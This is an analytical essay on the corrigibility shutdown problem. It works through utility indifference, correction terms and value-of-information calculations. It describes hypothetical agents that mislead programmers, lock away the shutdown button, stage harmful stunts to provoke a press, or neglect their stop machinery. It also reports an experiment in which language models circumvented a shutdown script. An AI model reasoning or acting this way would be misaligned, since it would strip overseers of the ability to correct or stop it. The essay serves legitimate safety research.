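# Whether an Agent Watches and Preserves Its Off-Switch: The Role of Its Beliefs About Being Shut Down

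## The shutdown button and what it is worth to watch it and keep it

A shutdown button, or off-switch, is the signal people use to tell an artificial agent to stop, together with the parts that carry the signal and obey it. On most machines, designing one is ordinary engineering. It becomes a theoretical problem when the agent chooses its actions by their expected consequences and can foresee its own shutdown, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of that goal if it keeps running. The *shutdown problem* is how to design a capable agent that still stops on request and doesn't try to influence whether people make the request. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem the mathematical form that much later work builds on in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and they used the button as a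 simple model of correction in general, not as a device for real systems.

Much of the discussion since then has concerned whether an agent would stop people from pressing the button. But the button also works only if the agent finds out that someone has pressed it, and only if the wiring, the software and any machines under the agent's direction still respond. Sensors, attention and maintenance all use resources. An agent that maximises expected utility will devote resources to them only as far as the expected benefit justifies, and that benefit depends on how probable the agent thinks a press is.

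The *predicted press probability* is the chance of a press according to the agent's accurate model of the world. The *as-if press probability* is the chance of a press that the agent acts as if it faces, whatever it would predict. The two are equal in an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Several proposed designs deliberately make them differ, and an agent built that way may correctly predict a press and still devote no resources to noticing it.

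### The three-step model

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent first takes an action, a₁, from a finite set. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, o, which shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. A utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence.

The agent plans backwards. For each pair of first action and observation, it works out the second action with the highest utility. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will choose that second action later. The expectation uses p(o ; a₁), the probability of each observation given the first action. The chance of a press therefore depends on what the agent does first, which might be a day's honest work or a false report that keeps the programmers calm.

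In this model, the agent gives up nothing to observe the button. The observation happens automatically between the two actions and is always accurate. This simplification is reasonable because Soares and colleagues were studying the agent's reasons to tamper with the button press, but it leaves out any decision about whether to look.

U combines two utility functions. The first, U_N, covers normal work. It is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and they want a button because they do not fully trust it. The second, U_S, rewards a safe shutdown. In the simplest version, U_S assigns a high utility, c_high, to any final action that counts as shutting down and a lower utility, c_low, to anything else. Soares and colleagues admit that a real U_S would be hard to write. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it dropped control of the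 heavy machinery at once, but dismantling everything first could keep parts of the agent active for days.

Their aim was to combine U_N and U_S into one function U that meets five conditions, usually called the five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if people press the button.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
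4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adopted all five items on the list and added a sixth, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still uses them to describe the problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter version, in which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

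Upkeep is less prominent in these lists than one might expect. Before presenting their model, Soares and colleagues say informally that a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least tell the programmers about the damage. None of their five desiderata repeats this. The fourth comes closest, but it concerns the agents that an agent builds, and Thornley's version has no equivalent condition. Soares and colleagues also noticed that the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict, because keeping the shutdown behaviour intact takes time and effort that could otherwise go towards maximizing U_N. They left open how much of either an agent should give up.

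### When shutdown pays too little, and when it pays too much

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to let U equal U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. This satisfies the first desideratum, because an agent that observes a press gets c_high if it shuts down and only c_low otherwise. Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues show how the second and third can fail.

Theorem 1 covers the case in which shutdown gives the agent too little utility. Suppose some first action slightly lowers the agent's normal utility but makes a press less likely. If c_high is below a certain threshold, the agent prefers this manipulative action to its default, because it makes the higher-utility outcome, no press, more likely. Let χ be the loss in normal utility, δ the fall in the chance of a press, v the action's utility if no press comes, and q the chance of no press under the default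 action. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever δ(v − c_high) is greater than qχ.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the default action is worth 100 if the button isn't pressed, and the chance of a press is 0.5. A misleading progress report lowers that value to 99 and the chance of a press to 0.1. If a safe shutdown is worth 90, the default action has an expected utility of 95 and the misleading report 98.1, so the agent misleads. It does so whenever a safe shutdown is worth less than 97.75.

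Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the agent values shutdown too highly and will accept a loss to make a press more likely. In an example with the same default, the agent can also perform a stunt that carries a utility penalty of 1 and alarms the programmers enough to raise the chance of a press to 0.9. The agent performs the stunt once the utility of shutdown exceeds 100.25. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button may do deliberate harm to make people press it.

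If the shutdown payoff is between 97.75 and 100.25, the agent loses more than it gains from either manoeuvre. This safe range shrinks as manipulation takes less from the agent's payoff, and when it takes only 0.1, the range runs from 99.775 to 100.025. An agent that can influence people at very little loss to itself therefore needs a shutdown payoff almost exactly equal to what it could earn by carrying on. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the balanced case with a casino game. A coin toss decides whether a gambler gets the red box or the blue one, and each holds $100. The house offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75% if the gambler accepts $90 in the blue one. Accepting would lower a certain $100 to an expected $97.50. When the prizes are equal, the gambler gains nothing by shifting the odds and so has no reason to pay for it.

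Holtman reproduced the pattern in a simulation. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and the people around it will press a "stop petrol car production" button at the end of the sixth step unless it lobbies them. Lobbying uses a tenth of a step's output. Each petrol car earns 2 units of reward before the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when Holtman set the reward for an electric car after the press at 1.5 or less, and for an earlier press when that reward was 2.5 or more. At exactly 2, it did not lobby.

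Such a balance is hard to keep. Holtman points out that the designers must fix the figure before the agent starts, because if people choose it at the time of the press, the agent has one more thing to lobby them about. Changing circumstances can also upset the balance. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that starts out balanced and then wins a lottery has a new reason to stay on. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the opposite case, in which a setback lowers what the agent expects from normal work and makes the shutdown payoff more attractive. Utility indifference is meant to keep the balance automatically by adjusting the agent's utility so that it expects the same amount with or without a press.

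Neither theorem shows how often a real system would face such a choice. Both assume that a suitable manipulative action exists and that the agent has no other objection to using it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises this point against shutdown arguments more broadly. An agent's goals may include respecting what people want, in which case avoiding shutdown would serve some of its goals and damage others. Thorstad is concerned with catastrophe, though, and accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.

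Thorstad looks most closely at an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained how to comply. These results concern tampering. The models did not have to spend effort noticing the shutdown, because they were told about it in a plain message.

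### Watching, preserving and influencing

*Watching the switch* means using resources to find out whether someone has pressed the button or is about to. Its worth to the agent is its *value of information*, the gain in expected utility from learning a fact before choosing. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational chooser's expected utility. Skyrms goes through the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and shows that the gain is zero only if the agent would act the same way whatever it saw, or is already certain what it will see. An agent that is certain no press will come therefore has no reason to look at its button, even when looking is free.

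Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change the thing observed. Lighting a match to check that it is dry breaks this condition, as does testing a shutdown mechanism by shutting down. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusion and then act on it. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by what it is a sign of as well as by what it causes. An agent that follows this theory may turn down a free look because accepting it would be a sign of something bad.

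*Preserving the switch* means spending resources to keep the button, its signal and the shutdown behaviour working, including in the agent's subagents and successors. An agent has *reflective consistency* if it would keep its way of making decisions even when it could rewrite itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of alignment research, explains why an off-switch needs this property. If a programmer adds a shutdown routine to an agent that wants only paperclips, the agent will still search for ways to make paperclips. If it understands its own code, it will find that deleting the routine is one of them. The agent will keep the routine only if its utility function gives it a reason to.

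Reflective consistency is a fairly weak requirement. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of expected utility. It would approve of building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it might also approve of building a maximiser, so it lacks the stronger property of reflective stability, which means building only successors that think as it does. Similarly, an agent may be willing to keep its shutdown button and still build a successor without one.

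*Influencing the button* means acting to raise or lower the chance of a press. Arbital treats this as a separate goal from preservation, and the simple combination of U_N and U_S shows why. An agent with that utility function wants to shut down if people press the button, so it has a reason to keep its shutdown routine and even to write one if none exists. But it will also try to cause or prevent the press if the two payoffs differ.

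*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes watching from influencing with a graph whose points are the variables of a decision problem and whose arrows are the causal links between them. A variable can have value of information for a decision only if it is not downstream of that decision. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. In the three-step model, the press is downstream of the first action and upstream of the second. The agent can therefore have a motive to influence the button when it chooses a₁, and a use for knowing the button's state when it chooses a₂.

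The framework relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x), which means that an outside intervention sets the variable X to x, replacing whatever would normally have determined it. An agent that observes a press of the shutdown button learns something about the likely causes, for instance that the programmers have seen something alarming. Under do(press), it learns nothing about those causes, because the intervention, not they, determined the press.

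*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines an agent as obedient if it shuts down with probability 1 under an intervention, written do(·), that sets the human's request to "shut down". It contrasts this with the weaker condition that the agent never in fact disobeys a request. An agent could meet the weaker condition by preventing any request from arriving, whereas the stronger one requires it to be ready for a request it does not expect.

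In the same paper, Carey and Everitt treat the human's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as three separate variables. A shutdown counts only if any subagents stop too, so an agent may decide to obey but be unable to, because it earlier built subagents that ignore the command. This suggests a distinction between the agent's side of the switch and the people's side. The agent's side is the sensor that detects a press and the machinery that carries out the stop. The people's side is their access to the button, which includes being able to reach it and knowing enough to use it when they should. An agent can maintain its own side and still block people's access, for example by locking the room where the button is.

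### What a look and a working switch are worth

Everitt and colleagues note that their diagrams show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. Measuring its strength requires numbers, so the example below is an original calculation based on the three-step model.

Suppose the agent gets 10 for continuing if the button has not been pressed, and 10 for stopping if it has. It gets 0 for continuing after a press or stopping without one. The two good outcomes are worth the same, so the imbalance behind Theorems 1 and 2 is absent. Let p be the probability of a press that the agent acts on.

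An agent that cannot look at the button expects a reward of 10(1 − p) from continuing and 10p from stopping, so the best it can expect is 10 times the larger of p and 1 − p. An agent with a perfect look always matches its action to the button and gets 10. Looking therefore raises the expected reward by 10·min(p, 1 − p). If looking also reduces its reward by 1, the agent looks only when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

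The same method gives the value of the shutdown machinery. An agent that has lost it can only continue, for an expected payoff of 10(1 − p). With the machinery and a free look, the agent would get 10, so the machinery is worth 10p. Without a look, the agent would stop only if p is above 0.5, so the machinery is worth 10·max(0, 2p − 1).

| Press probability p | Best blind action | Expected utility without a look | Value of a perfect look | Pays 1 to look? | Value of machinery with a free look | Value of machinery without a look |
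|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | continue | 10 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | continue | 9.8 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | continue | 7 | 3 | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | either | 5 | 5 | yes | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | stop | 9.5 | 0.5 | no | 9.5 | 9 |

The agent checks the button only when it is unsure whether it has been pressed. At p = 0.02 it keeps running without checking, so it misses every press. At p = 0.95 it shuts down without checking, though one time in twenty nobody has pressed the button. Its belief may be accurate in both cases. With these payoffs, the agent does better by missing a rare press than by checking for it.

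The value of the machinery follows a different curve. If looking at the button carries no penalty, the value rises steadily with p, so an agent that expects a press will maintain its ability to stop. If the agent cannot look, the machinery is worth nothing at any p up to 0.5. An agent that cannot stop also has no use for a sensor, so damage to either part removes the agent's reason to maintain the other, at least while a press is less likely than not.

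The table also shows why it matters when the as-if probability differs from the predicted one. An agent that predicts a press with probability 0.3 but chooses as the first row prescribes will not give up 1 to look at the button, even though looking is worth 3 by its own forecast. It would also trade away its shutdown machinery for any gain, however small.

Higher stakes can make up for a low probability of a press. Suppose that continuing after a press now gives the agent a payoff of −90 instead of 0. The look is then worth the smaller of 100p and 10(1 − p). At p = 0.02 that is 2, so the agent looks, as it would at any p from just above 0.01 up to 0.9. At p = 0 the look is still worth nothing, however large the penalty.

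An unreliable sensor makes matters worse. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones and the sensor is right 95% of the time, whether or not the button has been pressed. At p = 0.02, when the sensor reports a press, the chance that someone has really pressed the button is only about 28%. The agent still does better to continue, so the report doesn't change what it does. The sensor therefore has no value to the agent, even if checking it carries no penalty, which is Skyrms's first situation. Only a sensor that is right more than 98% of the time would have any value here. This problem does not arise in the three-step model, because the observation there is always correct.

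None of this determines how many resources an agent *ought* to devote to watching and preserving its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues warn against doing so "at all costs", since an agent might then pour valuable resources into checking and rechecking that it can shut down.

### Why accurate beliefs leave a motive to influence the button

An agent with accurate beliefs and balanced payoffs can still have an interest in whether people press the button. In the example, at p = 0.5, an agent that cannot look expects 5. If it first disables the button, p falls to 0, so it continues with confidence and expects 10. It would therefore give up as much as 5 in payoff to disable the button. It would give up just as much to make a press certain, since it could then stop with equal confidence. The agent values knowing which outcome it will face, though it prefers neither.

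Everitt and colleagues describe a similar effect in a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. More emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system can earn more by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) draws a related distinction for agents that learn their goals from human feedback. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent cannot push the result towards the goal it would prefer, and "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on the environment, not on the agent's actions. An unriggable process can still be open to influence, and the same is true of a shutdown button with equal payoffs. The agent has no reason to favour one outcome, but its actions can still affect the outcome, and it may gain by doing so.

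This motive is limited when looking only slightly lowers the agent's payoff. If looking lowers it by 1, the agent can always secure 9, so it will never give up more than 1 to make the press predictable. Heavier penalties strengthen the motive. In the version where the agent loses 90 by continuing after a press, an agent at p = 0.02 that can look for 1 would give up as much as 1 to rule out a press, compared with 0.2 under the original payoffs. The heavier penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to watch the button, but also a stronger reason to get rid of it.

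If checking the button is free and always accurate, the agent gets 10 whatever the probability p of a press, so it has no motive to influence the button. It also has no motive to maintain the part that people use. Suppose the button is on a wall and runs on a battery, and replacing the battery would reduce the agent's payoff by 0.1. The agent gets 10 whether or not people can press the button, so it lets the battery run down. While the battery lasts, the agent will give up as much as 10p to maintain its own shutdown machinery. Once the battery is dead, p is 0, and the agent has no reason to maintain that machinery either.

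## Agents that act as if the button will never be pressed

An agent that gives no weight to a button press has no reason to check its button or keep the machinery that obeys it. Utility indifference, in the form best known from *Corrigibility*, produces such an agent by design. Soares and colleagues make the shutdown payoff vary with the agent's prospects, which removes the motive for lobbying in Theorems 1 and 2 but also any interest the agent had in what happens after a press.

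### The correction term

Soares and colleagues left normal utility as it was and added an amount, f(a₁), to the shutdown utility:

- If o shows no press, U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂).
- If o shows a press, U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁).

The amount depends on the agent's first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

After a press, the term with the plus sign gives the agent a bonus equal to what it would have expected from normal work if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent loses nothing by being stopped. The term with the minus sign is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to get under U_S, so it doesn't gain from being stopped either.

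Because f is a function of a₁ alone, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses a₂, and adding the same constant to every option does not change which option is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the value of f depends on what the agent will do at the second step, which depends on U, which contains f. An agent that sees a press picks the action with the highest U_S, as if f were absent. This is Theorem 3, and it secures the first desideratum, that the agent stops when people press the button.

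Theorem 4 comes from working out the expected utility of a first action in each case:

- Without a press, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a₁], by definition.
- With a press, it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]. The two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press; a₁].

Both cases have the same value, so their average has that value too, however likely a press is. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent takes the first action with the highest E[U_N | no press; a₁]. By Theorem 5, before the agent observes the button, it chooses exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed the button would not be pressed. If it then observes no press, it continues to maximise U_N.

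In the earlier example of the misleading progress report, honest work was worth 100 without a press, the misleading report 99, and a safe shutdown 90. The correction is now 10 after honest work and 9 after the misleading report, so honest work is worth 100 and the report 99 whether or not people press the button. The agent does the honest work, even though the report would cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1.

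An agent can act as if the button will never be pressed without believing it. The agent needs a realistic model of the world to calculate f, and that model may well forecast a press with probability 0.5. Its predicted press probability is then 0.5, and its as-if press probability is 0. The forecast must be strictly between 0 and 1, because the formula compares what follows a press with what follows no press, and the comparison is undefined if either is impossible.

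In the three-step model, the agent learns of a press without giving anything up, so the theorems do not cover how much it would give up to look. An original calculation can use the earlier payoffs (10 for continuing without a press or stopping after one, 0 otherwise) and assume that the correction covers every choice the agent makes before it learns of a press. An agent that gives up 1 to look expects 9. An agent that continues without looking gets 10 if nobody has pressed the button. If somebody has, it gets 0 under U_S plus a correction of 10. It therefore expects 10 however likely it thinks a press is, and would not give up even a hundredth of a unit to look.

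### Heavy machinery that does not stop

Soares and colleagues describe an agent starting a construction project, in which all the heavy machinery will be controlled by software the agent has yet to write. The agent could write the software so that the machines halt safely when people press the shutdown button. This would take some time and computing power, and by Theorem 4 the agent will not spend any on this.

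The general result is Theorem 6. Suppose one first action is better by ε for normal work if the button is not pressed, and another is better by δ for a safe shutdown if it is pressed. The agent prefers the action that is better for normal work, however small ε is and however large δ is.

This example uses invented figures but follows the theorem's method. Writing the stop routine lowers normal utility from 1,000 to 999. Without the routine, the machines keep running after the button is pressed and do damage with a value of minus one million under U_S.

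| | With the stop routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 999 | 1,000 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 999 | 1,001,000 |
| Total utility after a press | 999 | 1,000 |

The correction grows by enough to offset the damage, plus one more unit because normal work has improved by one. The agent's own utility is therefore higher even if people press the button and the machines fail to stop. An agent that simply combined U_N and U_S, without the correction, would write the routine if it thought the probability of a press was above about one in a million.

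A more severe U_S would not help, since f compensates the agent for any penalty the designers add. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth desideratum, which requires the agent to behave exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed. A U_N maximiser would take the extra unit, so the agent must take it too.

The theorem establishes that the shutdown behaviour survives only where preserving it takes no effort. This is a poor guarantee for an agent that keeps acquiring hardware, starting new processes and rewriting its own code. The theorem does not imply that the agent will remove existing shutdown code, because finding and deleting code also takes effort. If the code doesn't interfere with its work, the agent may leave it alone for years. The agent may also build machines that can stop. It would probably give cranes an emergency brake, because collisions disrupt normal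 work, but it would make no effort to connect the brake to the shutdown button.

### The coin and the arm

Under Theorem 4, the agent will give up nothing just to change the probability that the button is pressed. It may still give something up to change the circumstances in which the button is pressed, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. The agent can either watch the coin or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

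If the agent only watches, whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on the coin. The chance of heads given no press is 0.5, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The chance of heads given no press is then 1, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent therefore builds it, and would give up as much as 5 in normal utility to do so.

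This is managing the news. The arm has no effect on the coin, which still lands tails half the time, as the agent's own model predicts. But when the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction then gives the agent what it expected given no press, which is the full 10 for heads. The agent can be described as acting on the absurd belief that the arm prevents tails, or as holding insurance against any loss that comes with a press. Both descriptions predict the same choices.

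The preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a million of paying 1,000. An agent that arranges for a press whenever the ticket loses values the plan at 999. It correctly predicts that a press is almost certain, but it buys the ticket as if it were certain to win. If it couldn't reach its own button, it could get a similar result by committing itself to do something destructive whenever events turn out badly, so that people press the button for it. Soares and colleagues count this as a breach of the third desideratum.

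The same reasoning works in reverse when a press follows good news. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent will dismantle it. This matters because an outcome that scores very highly under a faulty U_N may be what alarms people.

In an example made up for this report, a project has an even chance of success, which is worth 10 to the agent, and failure is worth 0. If the project succeeds, people will be alarmed and press the button four times out of five. If it fails, they won't press it. The agent assumes that no one will press the button, and since that would be evidence of failure, it puts the chance of success at only one in six and values the project at about 1.7. If it first locks the room where the button is, the lack of a press is no longer evidence of failure, and it values the project at 5. The agent would therefore give up as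 much as 3.3 to lock the room, even though it treats a press as impossible.

Soares and colleagues note the resemblance to evidential decision theory, which critics have long faulted for recommending similar behavior. They thought that replacing conditioning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and later designs do this with do(·). They were less hopeful about fixing the heavy machinery problem, because compensating the agent for damage done after a press is close to the core of the balancing method.

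### Armstrong's offset

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a co-author of *Corrigibility*, proposed the method five years before that paper, in *Utility Indifference* (2010). He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would plan to take control of the guard or the explosives first. But if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would leave them out of its plans, since a plan with fewer steps is more likely to succeed.

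The proposal concerns an event X, which either happens or does not. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to that point. Let U(E₁) be the AI's expected utility in those where X then happens, and U(E₀) its expected utility in those where it does not. In every world where X happens, the new utility function adds an offset to the old one:

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The two groups of worlds now have the same expected utility, and Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before X do not depend on the probability of X. Like f, the offset consists of a bonus and a penalty, but it is calculated separately for each history, while f in the three-step model is calculated once for each first action.

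Armstrong's 2010 report recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant and the AI can never conclude that one of the two results is impossible. That conclusion would make the formula divide zero by zero. An AI that cannot influence X also cannot make X depend on bad news, which matters in the case of the coin and the arm. A button pressed by a person lacks this protection, because the agent can give people reasons to press it.

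Armstrong expected that an AI that improves itself would normally replace its indifferent utility function with another indifferent one, but he warned that this was not automatic and that the AI might undermine the purpose of the offset in other ways.

Arbital restates the offset, θ, for an agent with two utility functions. θ is the most utility the agent could expect from normal work minus the most it could expect from shutting down. If the button is pressed, the agent receives θ on top of its shutdown utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who also co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objected that this fails once the agent makes a series of choices, because θ has to change along the way. Either the agent disapproves of the later values of θ, or it takes them into account in advance and stops caring about the shutdown utility.

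In an invented example, an agent expects a utility of 100 from normal work and 40 from shutting down, so θ is 60. It can discard its shutdown routine, which would raise the utility of normal work to 101 and cut the utility of shutting down to 10.

Suppose first that θ stays at 60. Discarding the routine would leave the agent with only 70 after a press, so it keeps the routine if it thinks the chance of a press is above about 3%. Then an unexpected contract raises the value of normal work to 150. A press would now lose the agent 50, so it has a reason to prevent one. Raising θ to 110 would make the agent indifferent to a press again, but it does not want that in advance, because by its present standard a later self with a θ of 110 would let people press the button at a loss of 50. If it can rewrite itself, it will fix θ at 60 permanently.

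Now suppose the agent's utility function includes the recalculated values from the start. If the agent discards the routine, the utility of normal work rises to 101, the shutdown utility falls to 10, and θ rises to 91. The agent then gets 101 whether or not the button is pressed, so it discards the routine. Arbital attributes this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which makes the bonus larger whenever that utility falls.

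A fixed offset thus leaves the agent with reasons to maintain its switch and to interfere with the button being pressed. Recalculating the offset removes both reasons.

An offset can also be based on a button that sometimes fails. Suppose every press has a tiny random chance of doing nothing, and when a press works, the agent receives what it would have expected from normal work if the press had failed. The mechanical arm then has no advantage over watching. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the coin would still be tails if the press had failed, so the compensation is 0 and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

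But the agent now acts as if every press will fail. For example, it would take a bet that costs 1 and pays 10 if people press the button and nothing happens. If a press has probability 0.5 and one press in a million fails, the bet loses almost the whole stake on average, but the agent values it at a gain of 4. Soares and colleagues made a similar complaint about the version Armstrong was about to publish in 2015. They wrote that it avoids the failure with the heavy machinery but still makes an agent take bad gambles, as if it held incorrect beliefs.

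That version appeared in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which covers the wider problem of agents that learn their values from people and may therefore want to control what they learn. In one example, an agent thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it judges its future actions by its current, divided values, not asking is worth 1.5 and asking is worth only 1, because if told "cake" it would bake one cake instead of causing three deaths. So it doesn't ask, even though asking carries no penalty. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the answer would change what the agent wants as well as what it knows.

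Armstrong's indifferent agent purely maximises one utility function before its goals are changed and another afterwards. It gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change, and news of the change has neither negative nor positive value for it. Armstrong seems to have seen this as a starting point, and hoped that others would build on it to make agents that want to learn new values "rather than simply being unopposed to it".

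### Compensation fixed at the moment of the press

The most recent round of this debate began with the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind *Corrigibility*, looked back on its work on the shutdown button and described the problem as unsolved. Raemon (2025) reprinted parts of the supplement in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to get its reasoning discussed. One commenter on the post replied with a model about two people walking around London.

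Bob is on his way to Tower Bridge, where he will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. He carries a radio receiver, and Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses the button, Bob learns that he will now be paid for reaching St Paul's Cathedral instead of the bridge. The device then uses Bob's location to calculate how long he would need to reach each place, and adjusts his payment so that his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, it adds £10 to make up for the 10-minute delay.

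Bob has no reason to grab the transmitter, either to press it or to keep Alice from pressing it. The commenter found that the model closely resembles Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known adjustment to the timing that stops the agent from managing the news. Suppose a traffic jam puts Bob 50 minutes from the bridge. If he presses the button now, the device compares the cathedral with a bridge that is 50 minutes away, so pressing doesn't make up for the time he has lost. Under f(a₁), the same press could have compensated him as though the jam had never happened.

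The same is true in the coin example. If the button is pressed after tails, the agent receives only what it could still expect after tails, which is nothing. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no more than watching, so the agent has no reason to build it.

This works only if the device has all the information Bob has. If Bob learns of the jam before the device registers it, he can press the button while the device still estimates that the bridge is 20 minutes away. He then walks 30 minutes to the cathedral, collects the extra £10, and ends up £30 better off than if he had gone on to the bridge. If he knows a shortcut to the bridge that the device doesn't include, he would rather Alice did not press the button. The commenter allows for traffic by having the button account for current conditions and forecasts, and suggests that the calculation could be part of Bob's utility function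 from the start, or that an actuary could do it afterwards with full knowledge of events. An artificial agent would meet the condition more easily than Bob does if its compensation were calculated from its own beliefs.

The commenter acknowledges that Bob will not give up even a second to prepare for a press. He could take a route that passes near both landmarks and be ready for either, but he would lose a minute. A shorter walk to the cathedral after a press is worth nothing to him, because the payment will make up for a longer one.

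The following calculation, which is original to this report, estimates how much time the detour would have saved Bob. Suppose the detour takes him one minute in any case and saves him ten minutes on the way to the cathedral if Alice presses the button. Let p be the predicted probability of a press. Counting every minute equally, the detour saves a net 10p − 1 minutes on average, so it is worth taking when p is above 10%. At p = 0.3, it would save two minutes on average.

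If Bob is on the direct route when the button is pressed, he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, and he receives an extra £10. After the detour, he is 21 minutes from each and receives nothing extra. The detour leaves him £1 worse off whether or not the button is pressed, so he stays on the direct route at every value of p.

An emergency shutdown widens the gap. If each minute of delay after a press does 100 times as much harm as a minute before it, the detour is worth taking once p exceeds about 0.1%. Bob still refuses, because the compensation rises with the harm. The harm from his refusal falls on Alice, or on whoever is waiting at the cathedral.

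The commenter does not discuss whether Bob should buy a new battery for his receiver. If the device checks only his location, he should consider it, because with a dead receiver he would miss the signal, walk to the bridge and get nothing. If he would lose £60 this way and a battery costs £1, he buys one when he thinks the chance of a press is above one in sixty. But he now also has a reason to care about Alice's button. At a 0.1 chance of a press, he would pay up to £6 to stop her pressing it if the shops were closed, but only up to £1 if they were open and he could buy a battery instead.

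If the device also compensates Bob for the dead receiver, he no longer cares whether Alice presses the button, but he no longer cares about the battery either. This is the dilemma of the fixed and recalculated offset again, and it probably affects any scheme of this kind. The agent neglects whatever the compensation covers, and anything left out for it to look after also gives it a stake in whether the button is pressed.

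### Whether the problem is solved

The commenter offered the model only as a solution to the "narrow problem" of switching an agent from one goal to another at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch, and wondered why MIRI still treats that problem as open.

MIRI's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a more demanding goal. The AI would not fight people over the button, would keep the code that swaps its goals even when it can edit that code, and would install the same button in any new AI it builds. MIRI held workshops on the problem, with participants including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and reports that nobody found a really good solution. It adds that the world has never made anything close to a full effort to find one.

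Its objection is that schemes of this kind amount to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. It argues that such an AI will terrify its users into pressing the button after every setback, because if a setback always leads to a press, and the AI believes a press is impossible, then the setback seems impossible too. A footnote weakens this claim to a failure that MIRI has seen in some of the proposals.

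The table sets the original five desiderata against the two designs and the two standards.

| Desideratum | Correction f(a₁) | Alice and Bob | Does the commenter count it? | Does MIRI count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop after a press | Met | Met if Bob hears the signal | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Do not prevent a press | Fails if a press would follow good news | Met if the device knows what Bob knows | Yes | Yes |
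| 3. Do not cause a press | Fails if a press can accompany bad news | Met on the same condition | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Build only agents that also obey | Fails | Fails | No | Yes |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Met, as if no press could come | Met in the same sense | Yes | Yes |

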